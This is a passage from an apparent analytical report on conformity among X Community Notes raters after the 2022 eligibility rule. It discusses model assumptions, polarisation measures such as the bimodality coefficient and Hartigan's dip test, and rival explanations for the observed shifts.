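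Raters cross from one side to the other because the platform adds the true average, c, back in a separate step. Before that step, the estimate is w(f − c), which for the rater at −0.1 is −0.48, still well below the average rater. Adding c = 0.5 raises it to +0.02. If the platform measured everyone from the average rater instead, conformity would narrow the gaps between people but move nobody across the line.

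A small change to the model gives the crossing a firmer basis. In the original, m comes from outside, and nothing requires raters' forecasts to be right. Suppose instead that raters correctly forecast the average honest rating of each note, which is the global mean plus the note intercept plus c times the note factor. Putting this into the formula for the best report gives, apart from noise,

> report = global mean + note intercept + ρ × leniency + g × (ρf + (1 − ρ)c)

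The average report then equals the forecast, so the raters have no reason to revise it. The last bracket is the formula for the estimated rater factor, with ρ in place of w. An algorithm that estimated the notes correctly would place raters nearer the majority, as the theorem describes.

But the same reports fit a different account, in which raters keep their true factors, each note factor is multiplied by ρ, and each note intercept rises by (1 − ρ)cg. With ρ at 0.8 and c at 0.5, the intercept of a note with a factor of 0.4 would rise by 0.04. Conformity could appear as a smaller minority or as slightly higher scores for notes the majority likes, and we cannot tell which from the ratings.

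X's heavier penalty on intercepts favours the account with a smaller minority, but its penalty on rater factors works against that account by pulling the factors' average towards zero. The theorems do not establish which effect is larger, because Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the penalties become negligible as the data grow.

### Whose consensus do raters expect?

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe in words minority-aligned raters drifting towards the majority, but their proofs use the weaker assumption that the forecast for a note is independent of the note's factor. Under this assumption, raters expect some notes to do well and others badly, but they do not systematically expect notes that lean towards the majority to succeed.

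A minority-aligned rater who understands the bridging rule may have no reason to conform. Such a rater will expect a note that only the majority likes to remain without a verdict, and so expect no penalty for an honest objection. The model cannot represent this outcome, because m always has a value and the rater can always be penalised for departing from it.

Some pressure remains even if everyone understands the rule. A note with an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.4 meets both of the basic conditions for Helpful status. With a global mean of 0.2 and average leniency, a rater at +0.6 would privately rate it 0.89 and a rater at −0.6 would privately rate it 0.41. The rater at −0.6 therefore has a reason to rate it higher than they privately would. A passing note with a factor of −0.4 puts the same pressure on the rater at +0.6. The pressure falls more heavily on the minority only if more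 of the passing notes lean towards the majority, or if raters treat popularity as a guide to the verdict. Both are plausible. Alimohammadi and colleagues allow for raters who average the earlier ratings they can see, and such raters will overestimate the chance that one-sided notes will pass.

The bias in note scores and the narrowing of differences between raters do not depend on which way raters' forecasts lean. The stronger claim, that conformity benefits the majority, needs evidence about what raters expect.

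The model also gives all raters the same target, apart from random errors unrelated to their side, but people on each side may overestimate how many others agree with them. If each rater's forecast included half of their own lean on a note, w in the earlier example would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and the apparent minority would be about 22% instead of 19%. If the forecast included all of their lean, the shrinkage would disappear.

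It matters even more whether people want to match the whole group or only those around them. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) simulated communities of ten people who had to find the better of two actions while also wanting to act like their neighbours. Stronger conformity made communities less likely to choose the better action. It also made it more common for people to act alike while some privately disagreed, which resembles what Alimohammadi and colleagues fear. Conformity could also split a community into two camps if the network contained certain kinds of clusters. Because this was rare and X rewards agreement with a single verdict, a common target is the better assumption for its scores, though it would be a worse one for contributors who rate to please their own side.

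### Controversial notes are harder to predict

The assumption that pressure rises with controversy is the hardest to defend. Alimohammadi and colleagues allow forecasts to be noisier on controversial notes, but this uncertainty does not make raters in the model more independent, because with squared losses only the average of a rater's forecast affects the rating they report. A rater who thinks the consensus is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0 reports the same 0.38 as one who is sure it is 0.8.

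When raters earn points for matches, by contrast, uncertainty reduces the gain from conforming, as it did for the contributor who expected to be outvoted. The pressure to conform may therefore be greatest on fairly predictable notes about which a rater holds an unusual opinion. However, a rater may feel that dissent is more conspicuous on a political note, or may expect to be wrong about such notes more often and worry about them more.

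The theorems still hold if pressure falls with controversy, because the calculations work for any pattern of ρ, but the size of the effect changes a good deal. Reversing the two-note example, so that ρ is 0.75 on the milder note and 1 on the more divisive one, raises w from 0.8 to 0.95. The cut-off moves from −0.125 to about −0.026, and the apparent minority rises from 18.75% to 23.7%, closer to the true share of 25%.

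### Missing ratings

Alimohammadi and colleagues assume in their model that every possible rating is equally likely to appear in the data. But real contributors choose what to rate, and the researchers' own finding that minority-aligned raters shifted away from controversial notes is evidence against this assumption.

How much this matters depends on why people skip notes. If minority-aligned raters rate fewer divisive notes in general, the algorithm could still recover the true intercepts from enough ratings, because those who do vote are representative of people with similar views. The problem is worse if raters skip the particular notes they dislike. Suppose half of the minority-aligned raters would privately rate a note 0.2 and half would rate it 0.6. If the first half don't vote, that side's average is 0.6 instead of 0.4, even though everyone who voted was honest. The result about honest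 reports then fails, and conformity adds bias to the error caused by skipping.

The honest benchmark is also optimistic because it assumes that the number of ratings per note grows without limit, while a real note may become Helpful with about ten ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated notes and raters that followed the algorithm's own assumptions. The algorithm still suppressed a substantial fraction of the notes defined as helpful in the simulation.

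### Three buttons and a pass mark

Contributors must choose one of three ratings, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, so they cannot submit a report of 0.38. Alimohammadi and colleagues treat the report as a hidden leaning behind the vote. A negative leaning becomes Not Helpful, a positive one becomes Helpful, and a leaning of exactly zero becomes Somewhat Helpful. Raters would then almost never choose Somewhat Helpful. A more natural assumption is that they choose the rating closest to their preferred report.

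The rater who privately puts the note at 0.2 would then honestly vote Not Helpful, but would vote Somewhat Helpful once conformity had moved the preferred report to 0.38. The vote switches when the report passes 0.25, which happens when ρ falls below about 0.92. Weaker pressure leaves this rater's vote unchanged. Across many raters with different opinions, some will always be close to a switching point, so the average vote can still move fairly smoothly. The effects therefore have the same direction, but the exact formulas do not apply to the ratings that X uses.

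The penalties are also uneven, but in the model all raters conform to the same degree. Someone with a Rating Impact of four, one point short of permission to write notes, has a strong reason to get the next rating right. Someone with fifty has little reason to worry about a single miss, and someone who never wants to write notes may not care at all.

If ρ varied between raters, each rater would have their own w, and the minority would still appear smaller as long as some of its members near the centre conformed. It could appear even smaller than the formula implies, because minority-aligned raters who have failed to match several verdicts are more likely to be just short of the pass mark, where one more match is worth the most.

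The model also omits X's filter, which removes raters whose ratings often differ from the final verdict. A minority-aligned rater who refuses to conform may therefore be missing from the final data, while one who conforms appears closer to the majority. In both cases, the minority looks smaller.

A fixed forecast cannot capture the effect of timing. Contributors normally get credit only for ratings made before a verdict, but Community Notes' documentation makes an exception for notes that flip between Helpful and Not Helpful. For these notes, ratings made before the latest flip count, including those made while the earlier verdict was in place, so a contributor who copied that verdict would be counted as disagreeing with the new one.

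### Other models of strategic raters

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users of a recommender system rather than a bridging rule. Its model has three tables: users' true preferences, the preferences they choose to reveal, and a simplified version that the system learns from what they reveal. The simplified version is a low-rank approximation, which summarises a large table using a few underlying patterns, much as X summarises disagreement with one axis. The users play a game with each other, because what the system learns depends on what all of them reveal. Alimohammadi and colleagues' raters instead each respond to a given forecast, so their model cannot show whether one person's conformity would encourage or discourage another's.

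Raters can also vote strategically to change the verdict. *Gaming Consensus* analyses coordinated groups that vote to create a false appearance of agreement across the divide. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, bad raters deliberately marked down helpful notes, and 5% to 20% of raters were enough to suppress the notes they targeted. Unlike conforming raters, who conceal their opposition, these raters exaggerate it. When a minority-aligned rater casts an unexpected vote, the platform cannot easily tell whether it is sincere dissent or sabotage, and penalising disagreement discourages both.

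## How researchers measure whether opinions form two camps

If minority-aligned raters conform, they should appear closer to the majority than they really are. To look for this in X's data, researchers need a number that describes how divided the raters are in a given week or month. Both Alimohammadi and colleagues, who study the September 2022 rule, and Bertani and colleagues, who study the switch to bridging, use the bimodality coefficient (BC). It is easy to calculate, but it measures only part of what people usually mean by polarisation. Raters can be divided in at least four respects:

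- **Bimodality:** their positions have two peaks with a gap between them.
- **Distance:** the two camps are far apart.
- **Balance:** the camps are of similar size.
- **Spread:** positions in general lie far from the average, whether or not there are camps.

The relative size of the two camps and the distance between them can change independently. If a minority loses half its members and the rest keep their positions, the camps become less balanced but stay just as far apart. The positions are those of raters and notes on an axis that X's model infers, so they do not directly describe public opinion.

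### The bimodality coefficient and its cut-off

The coefficient combines two older statistics. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the average from each position, dividing by the standard deviation, cubing the results and averaging them. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero. Kurtosis is the same calculation with fourth powers instead of cubes. It is high when a few people are very far from everyone else. Its lowest value is 1, which occurs when everyone is equally far from the average, as in two equal camps with no differences inside them. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3.

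> BC = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

The normal distribution therefore scores 1/3, and two equal camps with no internal differences score 1. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) traced the formula to the 1990 manual of the statistics program SAS, which listed it under "Miscellaneous Formulas".

The usual cut-off of 0.555 is the BC of a flat distribution. If positions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, their average square is 1/3 and their average fourth power is 1/5. The kurtosis is 1/5 ÷ (1/3)² = 9/5, and because the skewness is zero, BC is 5/9. This is a sensible benchmark because no symmetrical distribution with a single peak has a kurtosis below 9/5 (Klaassen and van Es, 2023, *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set*), so a symmetrical distribution that scores above 5/9 must have more than one peak.

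A lopsided distribution can have a high BC even with only one peak. One example is the gamma distribution with shape 0.5, which results from squaring numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. It has a single peak near zero and a long tail to the right. For a gamma distribution with shape k, the squared skewness is 4/k and the kurtosis is 3 + 6/k. When k is 0.5, these are 8 and 15, so BC is (8 + 1) ÷ 15 = 0.60, which would count as two camps under the usual rule.

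This happens in real data too. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) studied comments on American political videos on YouTube in 2020. It placed each user between −1 and 1 according to the leaning of the channels they commented on, then measured the distribution of users in each of 117,457 comment sections. BC was above 0.55 in 78% of the sections, but Hartigan's dip test, which tests more directly for multiple peaks, found significant evidence of them in only 3%. Some sections had as few as five users, too few for the dip test to find much. But in sections with at least 50 users, a separate method of counting peaks found only one peak in 87%, so BC was probably wrong about most of these larger sections.

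BC can also miss real camps. For two equal, normally distributed camps centred at +m and −m, each with standard deviation s, the average square is m² + s² and the average fourth power is m⁴ + 6m²s² + 3s⁴. With s at 0.5:

| Camp centres | Average square | Average fourth power | Kurtosis | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1.25 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 0.58 |
| ±0.8 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 0.51 |

The second population falls below the cut-off even though it clearly has two peaks, with raters only about 55% as dense in the middle as at either peak. Two equal, normally distributed camps produce two peaks once their centres are more than 2 within-camp standard deviations apart, but BC doesn't pass 0.555 until they are about 3.7 apart, so a fall below 0.555 is weak evidence that two camps have merged.

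Klaassen and van Es offer a stricter test. For any single-peaked distribution, lopsided or not, kurtosis minus squared skewness is at least 1.512, so a lower value proves that there is more than one peak. The gamma example gives 15 − 8 = 7, so the test correctly treats it as single-peaked. But the camps at ±1 give 1.72, so this test misses them too. It detects two equal normal camps only when they are at least about 5 standard deviations apart.

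### A smaller minority can raise the score

One might expect BC to fall when the minority shrinks. Suppose the camps stay at ±1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only their sizes change:

| Minority / majority | Squared skewness | Kurtosis | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.581 |
| 42 / 58 | 0.053 | 1.80 | 0.585 |
| 36 / 64 | 0.166 | 1.97 | 0.591 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.837 | 3.13 | 0.587 |
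| 10 / 90 | 1.462 | 4.78 | 0.515 |

As the minority shrinks, the distribution becomes more lopsided, which raises the numerator of BC, and its kurtosis rises, which raises the denominator. These changes nearly cancel out until the minority is very small, so BC is close to useless for detecting whether a minority has lost members. If everyone within each camp holds the same opinion, the changes cancel exactly, and BC is 1 whether the split is 50/50 or 90/10.

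### Why conformity need not lower it

BC does not change when every position shifts by the same amount or is rescaled by the same factor, because skewness and kurtosis are both calculated after subtracting the average from each position and dividing by the standard deviation.

The model of Alimohammadi and colleagues predicts this kind of change on average. In the earlier example, each estimated position was 0.8 times the true one plus 0.1. Camps at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would appear at −0.7 and +0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The camps are closer together but proportionally narrower, so BC is still 0.58. A fall in BC after the rule change would therefore have to come from something the average prediction leaves out.

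Estimation noise is one candidate. Suppose the true standard deviation within each camp is 0.3 and errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4. Together they give the earlier figure of 0.5, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². If conformity shrinks the true positions by a fifth and the errors stay the same size, the camps are at ±0.8 with an apparent standard deviation of about 0.47, and BC falls from 0.58 to 0.53. But in the model, part of a rater's random error belongs to their private opinion, so conformity shrinks that part too. Noise that stays the same size would have to come from elsewhere, such as raters' differing forecasts of the verdict or the rounding of opinions to three buttons.

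Noise can also change for reasons other than conformity. If raters submitted more ratings and the errors fell from 0.4 to 0.2, BC would rise from 0.58 to 0.70 even if their opinions and honesty stayed the same.

Uneven conformity would also lower the score. If half of a minority camp at −1 moved to zero while everyone else stayed where they were, BC would fall from 0.58 to 0.48. Uneven conformity seems more realistic than everyone conforming to the same degree, since some contributors care much more than others about being allowed to write notes. But BC would fall by the same amount if the people who moved had really changed their minds.

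### Testing for two peaks directly

Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, examines the shape of the distribution without using skewness or kurtosis. It uses a curve showing the share of raters at or below each position. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If there are two peaks, the curve steepens, flattens and then steepens again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest possible curve for a distribution with one peak.

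The test judges whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) explains that a flat distribution tends to produce larger dips than other single-peaked ones, so the test is cautious about rejecting a single peak. A long tail, as in the gamma example, does not mislead the test. The test can also detect camps that BC misses. In simulations with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test usually detected two equal normal groups once they were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The camps at ±0.8 are farther apart than that, at 3.2 standard deviations.

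The dip test is less useful for tracking change. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip* that the typical dip gets smaller as samples grow, so raw values from samples of different sizes are not comparable. In very large samples, even trivial irregularities become statistically significant. Their proposed score takes the raw dip, subtracts the average dip for samples of the same size from a flat distribution, and divides by the standard deviation of those dips. This works well for judging whether there is one peak. But when there are two, their derivation shows that the score grows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many raters would double it even if the distribution kept its shape. Comparisons between months should therefore use random samples of equal size.

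Silverman's test replaces each rater with a small bell curve, adds the curves up, and widens them until the total has only one peak. If this takes unusually wide curves, there were probably two or more peaks. With unlimited data, the camps at ±1 would need curves with a standard deviation of about 0.87, and the camps at ±0.8 would need about 0.62. According to *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018), this test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples, meaning that it finds real peaks more often. It is less reliable when there are isolated raters far out on the axis, because they form small bumps that only wide curves can remove.

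Neither test measures how far apart the camps are in ordinary units, or whether the smaller one holds 45% of raters or 20%.

### Fitting two groups

Mixture models can test whether the data contain groups. The researcher fits one bell curve, then two, and checks whether two fit significantly better. The method also estimates each group's average position, its spread and the share of people in it.

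In *Detecting Bimodality in Astronomical Datasets*, Ashman, Bird and Zepf (1994) studied a method that looks for two groups by checking whether two bell curves fit the data better than one. They warned that it does not strictly test for two peaks, because two groups that lie close together can form a single hump. It can also find two groups where there is only one, because two bell curves usually fit a "boxy" distribution, with a flat top and short tails, better than one does.

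Ashman's D is the distance between the centres of the two groups divided by their standard deviation. If the groups differ in width, the usual formula divides by the square root of their average variance. Equal groups show two peaks only when D is above 2. A smaller camp has to be further away to have its own peak, and Klaassen and van Es calculated that when D is 3, the smaller camp needs about 20% of the population. D describes separation well once there is good reason to believe that two camps exist, but it cannot be used to establish that they do, and it does not account for their relative size.

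### Measuring distance and size together

Van der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a measure for answers in ordered categories. The measure equals +1 if everyone chooses the same category, 0 if people are spread evenly over all the categories, and −1 if half choose each of the two extreme categories. It can be used for survey answers or for ratings of a single note, which have three options. If 45 people rate a note Helpful, 10 Somewhat Helpful and 45 Not Helpful, the measure is −0.7.

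Researchers must first divide a continuous axis of positions into categories, and the result depends on where they place the cuts. With five categories, raters split equally between the first and fifth score −1, while raters split equally between the second and fourth score about +0.17, slightly on the side of agreement. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino and colleagues found the same sensitivity to distance in artificial data. The measure did not flag a distribution with two visible peaks, but it did flag a similar one whose peaks were further apart.

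The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray designed an index specifically for polarisation, in *On the Measurement of Polarization* (1994). They reasoned that people feel polarised when they identify with a group of some size and feel distant from another group. For every pair of groups, counted in both directions, the index adds up

> (own share)^(1 + α) × other share × distance

where α (alpha), a number above zero and up to about 1.6, sets how much weight group size receives. With two camps and α at 1, this simplifies to one share times the other times the distance between them. Equal camps at ±1 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.50.

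The index depends on both distance and balance, but researchers have to define the groups before they can calculate it. Splitting a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 down the middle gives two halves with averages of about ±0.8. The index is then 0.40, the same as for two real camps at ±0.8. Duclos, Esteban and Ray published a version in 2004 that uses the whole distribution and needs no dividing line.

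The measures disagree even on simple cases. In this comparison, each camp has a standard deviation of 0.5 except in the fourth row, where conformity has reduced it to 0.4.

| Population | Peaks | Overall standard deviation | BC | Ashman's D | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camps at ±1, 50/50 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Camps at ±0.8, 50/50 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
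| Camps at ±1, 20/80 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| First row after uniform conformity | 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| One bell curve, cut in the middle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | – | 0.40 |

Only the overall standard deviation and the Esteban–Ray index detect the conformity in the fourth row. Both depend on the units of the axis, which X's model does not fix, so neither is an obvious choice for studying conformity.

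### When the positions come from a model

The model's predictions depend on the rater and note factors only through their product. Multiplying every note factor by 1.25 and dividing every rater factor by 1.25 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes raters appear a fifth closer together. Conformity produced the same change in the example. So researchers must choose between measures like BC, which are unaffected by changes of scale but cannot detect uniform conformity, and measures that can detect it but whose results may reflect only a change of scale.

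The penalties on large factors determine the factors' scale but do not keep it constant. With equal fixed penalties on each rater factor and each note factor, the total penalty is lowest when the squared rater factors and the squared note factors have equal sums. If the number of raters doubled by adding people similar to the existing raters, and the number of notes stayed the same, every rater factor would shrink by about 16%. A study that reports a fall in the average size of rater factors needs to rule out this explanation.

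The sign of the axis is also arbitrary, so Alimohammadi and colleagues orient it after each weekly fit to make the majority negative. This works while one side is clearly larger. If the sides are nearly equal, a few new raters can change which one is larger, and "minority" then refers to the other group.

**Sparse raters.** The penalty also pulls raters with little data towards zero. As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain, each rater's penalty is fixed while the weight of their data grows with every rating. If everything else in the model is held constant, the share of a rater's true position that survives is

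> S ÷ (S + 0.03)

where S is the sum of the squared factors of the notes they rated. Someone at −0.6 who rates ten notes with factors of 0.5 has an S of 2.5 and appears at −0.59. If they rate ten notes with factors of 0.1, S is 0.1 and they appear at −0.46. A contributor who avoids divisive notes can therefore look more moderate without casting a single insincere vote. This matters because Alimohammadi and colleagues found that minority-aligned raters did shift away from controversial notes.

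With other methods, sparse data can instead produce false outliers. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) inferred the ideology of accounts on the social network Gettr from who interacted with whom, and influential accounts with few interactions could wrongly appear as outliers. Researchers need to know how their method treats sparse data before they interpret the centre or tails of a distribution.

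Alimohammadi and colleagues refit the model each week to all ratings up to that date, so a sudden change in voting would appear as a slow drift. Suppose a contributor with 100 past ratings adds five a week and starts voting like someone at −0.3 instead of −0.6. After four weeks, only 20 of their 120 ratings reflect the new behaviour, and their estimated position is roughly −0.55. Successive weekly estimates also share most of their data, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Fitting the model to each month's ratings separately avoids the lag but leaves fewer ratings per person, which makes the estimated positions noisier.

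New raters can change the distribution of opinions even if existing raters keep the same views. Suppose a population consists of two equal camps at ±1, and newcomers at exactly zero join until they make up 20% of it. The bimodality coefficient (BC) falls by 20%, from 0.58 to 0.47, although both camps are still there. Following the same people over time, as Bertani and colleagues do in one of their checks, removes this direct effect. Newcomers can still affect the results indirectly, because the model places those people relative to everyone else and newcomers can change the axis itself.

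Two groups that disagree sharply may occupy the same place on a single axis. Wojcik and colleagues saw little gain from adding a second axis when they modelled the small early dataset. Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters and found that a second axis improved predictions of ratings the model had not been trained on, while a third added little. Their first axis corresponds to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. In a one-axis fit, a note that divides people by their trust in institutions looks only mildly divisive. A fall in BC on that axis could therefore mean that raters had begun to disagree about something else.

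### Comparing positions with outside measures of ideology

Researchers can find out what the axis represents by comparing it with information from outside Community Notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this for 13 countries and found that the axis lines up with a left–right scale. Such agreement can justify calling one side left and the other right, and makes it less likely that the axis is merely a product of the rating system.

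This correlation is much less useful for measuring conformity, because it does not change when all positions shift by the same amount and shrink by the same factor. If rater factors correlate at 0.8 with a survey measure of ideology, they will still correlate at 0.8 after everyone has moved a fifth of the way towards the majority. Alignment with a left–right scale also does not show that one axis is enough. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work on legislatures by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), which found that when parties are strongly polarised, a single axis can fit the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

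A reconstruction of the model that reproduces X's verdicts also does not confirm anyone's place on the axis. In a check on an earlier one-axis model, Andreou and Sirivianos used their estimated note intercepts to separate notes that X had shown from notes it had rejected. Given one note of each kind, the intercept ranked the shown note higher 99.3% of the time. The note factor, which places a note on the axis, did so only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is expected, because the factor is not meant to measure helpfulness.

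Outside data would be more useful if it covered the same contributors before and after a rule change. If the apparent minority shrank while the ideological mix of active raters stayed the same, it would be less likely that minority contributors had left. Ashman and colleagues describe a comparable case in astronomy. The chemical composition of star clusters in the Milky Way suggested two populations, and differences in the clusters' motion and location supported the division.

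An ideology score cannot show what someone privately thought of a particular note. A conservative contributor who gives a Helpful rating to a note favoured by the left may be trying to match the verdict, or may have checked the source and found that the note was right.

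## Did raters conform after the 2022 eligibility rule?

Raters on the minority side of the axis appeared to move towards the majority in late 2022, but the evidence that the new eligibility rule caused this is weak. It comes from Alimohammadi and colleagues, who compared ratings before and after Twitter introduced Rating Impact, the score contributors need to write notes. They interpreted several changes, taken together, as a sign of strategic conformity. Most of these changes have other plausible causes, and two are hard to reconcile with conformity.

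### The changes in the data

X publishes contributors' ratings but not their positions on the axis, so Alimohammadi and colleagues estimated the positions with X's open-source code. They used data from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023 and refitted the model each week to all ratings up to that point. They compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. Twitter announced the rule on 7 September, but they chose the later date as a cautious estimate of when it began to affect the data.

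| Measure | Change | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% to 36.2% | – |
| Minority-aligned raters' average distance from zero | 0.522 to 0.413 | ±0.177, ±0.215 |
| Notes' average distance from zero | 0.451 to 0.408 | ±0.25, ±0.233 |
| Correlation between alignment and ratings | 0.792 to 0.525 | p = 0.004 |
| Bimodality coefficient (BC) of raters | Drop of 0.022 | p = 0.003 |
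| BC of notes | Drop of 0.010 | p = 0.017 |
| Share of minority-aligned raters' ratings going to controversial notes | Down 7.5 points relative to other raters | 0.8 to 14.3 points |
| Controversial posts whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% to 12.6% | 4.4–8.4%, 10.9–14.6% |
| Other posts whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% to 19.9% | 2.7–13.8%, 15.1–25.8% |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 to 0.163 | 0.060–0.125, 0.143–0.184 |

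Alignment here is the rater factor multiplied by the note factor, so it is high when a rater and a note are on the same side. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed.

The paper labels the ± figures as confidence intervals, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because confidence intervals that wide are implausible for an average over hundreds of raters. The fall from 0.522 to 0.413 could easily be chance if the label were right, but if the figures are standard deviations, it is far too large to be chance and its cause is an open question.

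The minority's share depends heavily on who counts as a rater. In a separate test of 1,052 people who were active before October, 354 (33.7%) were on the minority side just before the cut-off, against 41.6% in the main comparison. This 7.9-point difference in starting share is larger than the reported fall of 5.4 points.

### Which raters did the rule bind?

Several changes came close together in late 2022:

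| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 September | Newcomers need a Rating Impact of five to write notes. Twitter starts extending Helpful notes to half of its US users |
| 1 October | Cut-off in the study |
| 6 October | Twitter announces that all US users will see Helpful notes |
| Late October | Elon Musk buys Twitter |
| 11 December | Twitter starts letting people worldwide see and rate notes |
| 21 December | The requirement of five points extends to earlier contributors |

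Until 21 December, nearly three months after the study's cut-off, people who had joined before September could therefore keep writing notes without earning points. Even after that date, according to the notice that BGR reproduced, those who already had enough Rating or Writing Impact did not need to earn more.

This is a problem for the test that was meant to separate changed behaviour from changed membership. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared "early users", who were rating before 1 October, with "new users", who started between then and 1 January 2023. For each person, they measured the change from the first estimated position after 1 October to the first after 1 January. Early users moved towards the majority by an average of 0.049, with a confidence interval from 0.033 to 0.067. New users moved an average of 0.003 in the other direction, with an interval that included zero.

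Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that the early users, who lived through the policy change, became more strategic. But these users were exempt from the requirement for 81 of the 92 days between the two dates, while it applied to new users from their first day.

The ratings don't fit well with the explanation that new users conformed from the start and so had no reason to change. If they had conformed, they should have looked more like the majority than early users did, but 50.3% of them were on the minority side in the first period and 49.5% in the second, compared with 31.4% and 24.8% of early users. The explanation works only if new users privately leaned much further towards the minority side than their ratings suggest. Research on other systems also suggests that early users are unlikely to have conformed most. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of votes in online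 communities, found that peripheral members deferred more than core members, and cites similar results for inexperienced reviewers in online ratings.

The movement of early users does not fit the researchers' model very well either. In the model, conformity pulls everyone towards the average rater. Early users were already more majority-aligned than newcomers, so conformity should have moved them, as a group, slightly back towards the average. Instead they moved further towards the majority, which conformity would explain only if they expected verdicts to follow the majority's taste rather than the average rater's.

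The comparison rules out some simpler explanations. Newcomers were almost evenly divided, so their arrival alone would have increased the minority's share. A shift in the zero point of the axis would have moved both groups in the same direction. The result also holds with different software, though it is smaller. With part of X's code from May 2025, the share of early users on the minority side fell by 3.0 points instead of 6.6, while the share of new users on that side rose by 0.8 points.

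Early users had some reasons to agree with the consensus. X's filter on raters whose votes too often failed to match the verdict also applied to them, and some knew about it. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022) preserves a note, rated on 7 November 2022, that linked to X's explanation of the filter. But the filter was probably in force before and after October, so it cannot by itself explain a change between the two periods.

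The risk of losing the right to write notes gave early users a reason to write ones the consensus would like. It gave them less reason to rate insincerely, because they needed further Rating Impact only after losing that right. They could also see their new scores, and some people will work to raise a score even if it brings them no benefit. This is probably the best remaining argument that Rating Impact affected early users before December, but it relies on pride or competitiveness rather than eligibility.

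### Better notes would leave similar traces

X's explanation of the rule suggests that it could also have reduced disagreement by improving the notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and other members of the team that built the system recall that the quality of contributions during the pilot was very mixed, and that before the wider launch they developed the requirement that contributors earn the right to write notes. When X extended the requirement in December, it said that the requirement had led to better notes, but gave no figures.

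If the rule kept out people who would have written partisan or careless notes, raters on both sides would have had more to agree about. Notes would sit closer to the centre of the axis, as the study found. With fewer divisive notes to rate, raters would also tend to look more moderate, because the model's penalty pulls their estimated positions towards zero when their ratings reveal little about their side. The rule would then have caused the change without anyone rating insincerely.

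Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that note factors depend on which notes people write and which of those attract enough ratings, as well as on how raters behave. They see the shift in note factors as a sign that minority-aligned writers moved towards the centre. That may be true, but the average over all notes could also have shifted because some writers stopped or because newcomers wrote different notes.

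Early users may also have come to agree through discussion. In *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities*, Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2024) describe an invitation-only chat server where Twitter brought together early contributors of different political views. These contributors argued about what makes a note helpful, shared sources and worked out guidelines that Twitter later built into the product. People who settle on common standards will rate more alike, but newcomers who missed those discussions might not. The server was small, so this could explain only part of the shift.

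### Visibility, growth and a new owner

The study's cut-off falls five days before Twitter made notes visible to all US users. Digital Trends' *More Twitter users to soon see fact check notes on tweets* quotes the September plan to show them to half of US users, and TechCrunch's *Twitter is making its crowdsourced fact-checks visible to all U.S. users* covers the full launch in October. The later period also includes the December expansion, reported by Social Media Today. The public launch could therefore explain a change starting at the beginning of October at least as well as the eligibility rule could.

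*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once a note was displayed, raters whose views differed from its author's rated it significantly less favourably. The drop was larger for notes that later disappeared. This effect would make raters look more divided, so it would tend to hide conformity in the measures of polarisation rather than imitate it. But it could also cause controversial notes to lose Helpful status more often.

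A larger audience may also have made agreement more attractive, without any threat of a penalty. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at X, say that contributors find it satisfying to rate a note that later appears widely. Until September 2022, few people outside the pilot could see a successful note. From October, notes that passed reached readers across the country, so contributors who enjoyed helping a note reach them would have had more reason to look for notes with a good chance of passing.

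The programme was also growing quickly. Twitter had about 15,000 contributors in the pilot and planned to add roughly 1,000 a week, which implied about 19,000 by the public launch. Each new contributor affects the axis on which the model places everyone else.

The change of ownership is a particular problem for comparisons between the two sides. Alimohammadi and colleagues compare minority-aligned raters with the rest, which assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. But Musk's takeover, the layoffs that followed and the midterm elections on 8 November probably affected left-leaning and right-leaning users differently. Yoon and colleagues' interviewees thought the early contributors' server leaned left. If raters in general also leaned left, the minority side was mostly conservative and had its own reasons to use the site differently that autumn.

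### The weaker link between alignment and ratings

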